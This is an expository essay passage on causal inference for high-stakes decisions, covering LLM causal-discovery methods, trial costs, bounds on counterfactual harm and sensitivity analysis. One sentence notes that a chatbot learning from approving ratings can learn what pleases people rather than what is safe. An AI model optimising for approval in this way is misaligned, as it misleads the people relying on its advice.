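*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) uses the language of experiments to describe questions put to a language model. The questions help solve problems from Corr2Cause, the early test of which causal conclusions follow from a set of correlations. Instead of giving the conclusion directly, the model proposes several causal graphs. A separate program then asks the model questions to which the graphs give different answers, such as whether C would change if somebody set A. After each answer, the program uses Bayes' rule to raise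 the probability of the graphs consistent with it. This method raised the score of the open-weight model GLM-5.1 from 34.2 to 93.2 out of 100.

These "interventions" don't actually change A, and the answers come from the same language model that proposed the graphs. The method may help the model use information it already has, but it adds no evidence about the world. For example, A → B → C and A ← B → C produce the same pattern of correlations, so we would need a real experiment that sets A to find out whether C changes.

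The supporting evidence also has problems. One yes-or-no answer cannot pick out one graph from eight, yet Roy and Parbhoo's theorem implies that a single question identifies the right graph with at least 92% probability when the model errs 1% of the time. In their larger test, every correct answer is "no", so a program that always said no would have beaten their method.

### When such feedback is enough

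The clinic's text messages are close to an ideal case for trial and error, partly because the program picks the patients at random. If receptionists chose the wording, they might send the firmest message to people who often miss appointments, which would make it look ineffective. The learner's actions have to vary independently of whatever else affects the result, though not necessarily by a fair coin toss. Kern, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms for reliable decision-making need causal reasoning*, note that reinforcement learning often meets this condition because a known rule chooses each action. A hospital that always follows its model's advice doesn't meet it, so its records can seem to confirm the model's mistakes.

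The clinic also has to measure the right thing. It counted replies, but it presumably wants patients to turn up, and the wording that gets the most replies may not bring in the most patients. Sending more messages would identify the wording that gets the most replies more reliably, but it wouldn't show whether that wording improves attendance. A chatbot that tries out different answers and counts approving ratings has the same problem, because it can learn from the ratings which advice pleases people but not whether that advice is safe.

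Results also go out of date. Patients may stop noticing a message they have seen many times, or the clinic may start treating a different population. The program has recorded only which wording worked before, so it has to run new trials. By Richens and Everitt's theorem, an agent that coped with enough such changes without new trials must have learned a causal model.

Finally, a failed message does little damage. The clinic can send another one, and hardly anyone would object to taking part. With pneumonia, a mistake may kill the patient, and nobody could ethically run the experiment because doctors already have good reason to believe that asthmatics need hospital care. Random assignment is easiest to defend when people don't know which option is better, and when participants have agreed to it or have little to lose.

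Trial and error works best where mistakes matter least, but the argument about AI is mainly concerned with serious mistakes. Trial and error also depends on people who understand something about causes, enough to realise that receptionists should not choose the messages and that a reply is not a visit. The program can do without a causal model partly because its designers have already thought about these issues.

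### What it costs to find out

Even a permissible experiment has a price. Suppose 60% of patients recover with one treatment and 50% with another. The usual formula for the number of patients needed in each arm of a trial is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²

where p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the recovery rates. The number 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. Here the formula gives 385, and a slightly more exact version gives 388, so the trial needs about 390 patients per arm. If the 390 patients in the worse arm had received the better treatment, about 39 more of them would have recovered.

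Detecting a smaller difference between treatments takes more patients and leads to more lost recoveries. A trial needs about 1,530 patients per arm to distinguish a 60% recovery rate from a 55% one, and about 77 fewer patients recover than if everyone had received the better treatment. The total loss is larger because the increase in patients outweighs the smaller loss for each patient in the worse arm.

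Whether 39 recoveries is a large loss depends on what would have happened without the trial. If the hospital would have given everyone the worse treatment, the trial loses no recoveries. If 10,000 later patients then receive the better treatment, about 1,000 more of them will recover. A bandit algorithm can reduce the loss by moving patients to the better treatment as evidence builds up.

Rarer harms take more cases to detect. If a harm occurs in each case with probability p, the chance of not seeing it in n cases is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For p = 1/1,000, this chance falls to 5% when n is about 3,000. An organisation therefore needs about 3,000 cases without the harm before it can say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000. A system that passed this test could still harm nearly a thousand people if it advised a million.

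That calculation also assumes that somebody can recognise the harm, as with a sudden allergic reaction. The harm from bad advice is usually less obvious. If 1% of patients die anyway and the advice raises this to 1.1%, nobody can tell which deaths the advice caused. A trial would need about 163,000 patients per arm to detect the increase.

ACED's agents didn't have to account for any of this, because they could experiment without penalty. On a real ward, 15 batches of 400 would involve 6,000 patients, and an agent still looking for the right control could expose some of them to a harmful one.

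### Harm that a trial cannot count

A trial can be so large that luck plays no part and still not show how many people the treatment killed. Suppose 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive with treatment. Let h be the number in every hundred who would live without the treatment but die with it. The two survival rates then determine the size of every other group:

| | Would die untreated | Would live untreated |
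|---|---|---|
| Live with treatment | 30 + h | 50 − h |
| Die with treatment | 20 − h | h |

No group can have fewer than zero people, so h can be anything from 0 to 20. If h is 0, the treatment saves 30 people and kills nobody, and if h is 20, it saves 50 and kills 20. Both fit the trial results, which is why the earlier comparison of two treatments with equal survival needed an assumption about who had the allergy.

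Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that no amount of trial data can narrow this range unless the data include more facts about each patient. Website operators face the same problem when they test a new design. If half the visitors to each version click, the new design may affect nobody, or it may lead one half of visitors to click and stop the other half from clicking.

More facts about the patients can help a great deal. Suppose a blood test divides them into two equal groups. With treatment, survival rises from 20% to 100% in the first group and falls from 80% to 60% in the second. The overall rates are still 50% and 80%, but the separate results show that the treatment kills at least 20% of the second group, or 10% of all patients. The range for h narrows to between 10 and 20. If the hospital treated only the first group, 90% of its patients would survive. It can learn this only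 if somebody thinks of the blood test, or at least records its result.

Ordinary medical records can also narrow the range, though they could not replace the trial. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) gives formulas, originally from Tian and Pearl, for combining a trial with records of similar patients whose treatment was chosen by them or their doctors. Suppose 90% of the patients in the records survived, but the trial shows that only 80% would survive if everyone were treated. Then at least 10% survived but would have died with the treatment. Those patients must have gone untreated, so h is at least 10.

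These calculations assume that each patient would definitely either live or die under each option. Watson and Beckers also consider outcomes that stay partly random even when everything about the patient is known. If every patient had the same 50% chance of surviving untreated and the same 80% chance with treatment, their definition would count 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% as harmed. If those figures are only averages and patients' chances vary in unknown ways, the range is again 0 to 20%. It narrows to between 6% and 14% if everyone's chance of survival is between 10% and 90% under both options. A trial may contradict that last assumption but cannot confirm it.

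Some statisticians think decisions should not depend on such a number at all. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, prefer to call a treatment harmful if it lowers expected utility, which a trial can measure. They show that counting the people harmed can lead in a circle, using an invented example about tuberculosis with outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects):

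| | Outcomes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for one-sixth of patients, 4 for the rest | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths, 6 for the rest | 3.5 |

At least half the patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. A doctor who switches whenever a new treatment helps at least as many people as it harms will therefore end up prescribing weak antibiotics. But at least two-thirds of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than on nothing.

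This is a good objection to counting how many people are harmed while changing the baseline at each step. It is weaker against Richens and colleagues' measure, which weighs each loss by its size. If every treatment is compared with the same default, each gets a single number, so the ranking cannot be circular. Doctors who care only about expected utility can therefore rely on the trial, but those who give extra weight to harm may have to choose a treatment knowing only the range of h.

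### When nobody can run the trial

Kern and colleagues note that randomised data are rare in high-stakes settings, where random assignment is often impractical or unethical. Without such data, developers have to estimate the effects of actions from existing records. Unlike ordinary prediction, causal estimation at least addresses the right question of what would happen if somebody acted differently.

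The first step is to ask whether infinitely many such records would be enough to answer that question. Kern and colleagues call this property *identifiability*. It usually requires assuming positivity and no unmeasured confounding, as predictions from human ratings also did, and assuming that one person's outcome does not depend on what others received.

Only then is it worth asking whether the data are good and plentiful enough for a precise estimate. Public agencies may have millions of records about people who received help, but the records rarely show how caseworkers decided whom to help. If caseworkers picked the people who seemed most motivated, the help will look more effective than it was.

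Chance sometimes helps create comparable groups. Kern and colleagues mention temporary faults and programmes that reach some regions before others. If a hospital's warning system fails for a week, the patients who arrive that week are probably much like those of the week before, so comparing the two groups is like running a small trial.

Otherwise, researchers can use *sensitivity analysis* to work out how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. In the kidney stone records, the success rate of open surgery was about five points higher after adjustment for stone size, but experienced surgeons may have performed more of those operations. Suppose experience raises the success rate of either operation by 10 points. The difference would disappear if, among patients with stones of the same size, experienced surgeons treated 75% of those who had open surgery and 25% of those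 who had keyhole surgery. The calculation can't show whether that happened, but the hospital can ask its staff whether the split was that uneven.

Kern and colleagues argue that systems for high-stakes decisions must take a causal approach, and that developers should treat unverifiable assumptions as a "red flag". They are less strict about music recommendations, where a mistake matters little. They also warn that a causal estimate based on speculation can do harm by giving people false confidence. This advice is sensible, but a hospital has to treat its patients whether or not it uses such a system, and its doctors rely on unverified assumptions too. The system's assumptions should be compared with the doctors' assumptions rather than with certainty.

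Even prediction without causal analysis depends on such assumptions. Kern and colleagues say that prediction may be enough to decide when to discharge a patient, because the decision typically doesn't affect the course of the disease. The asthma rule shows the risk of assuming the same about admission. A causal analysis of the pneumonia records might not have produced a safe rule either, because the records would have contained few or no comparable asthmatics treated at home.
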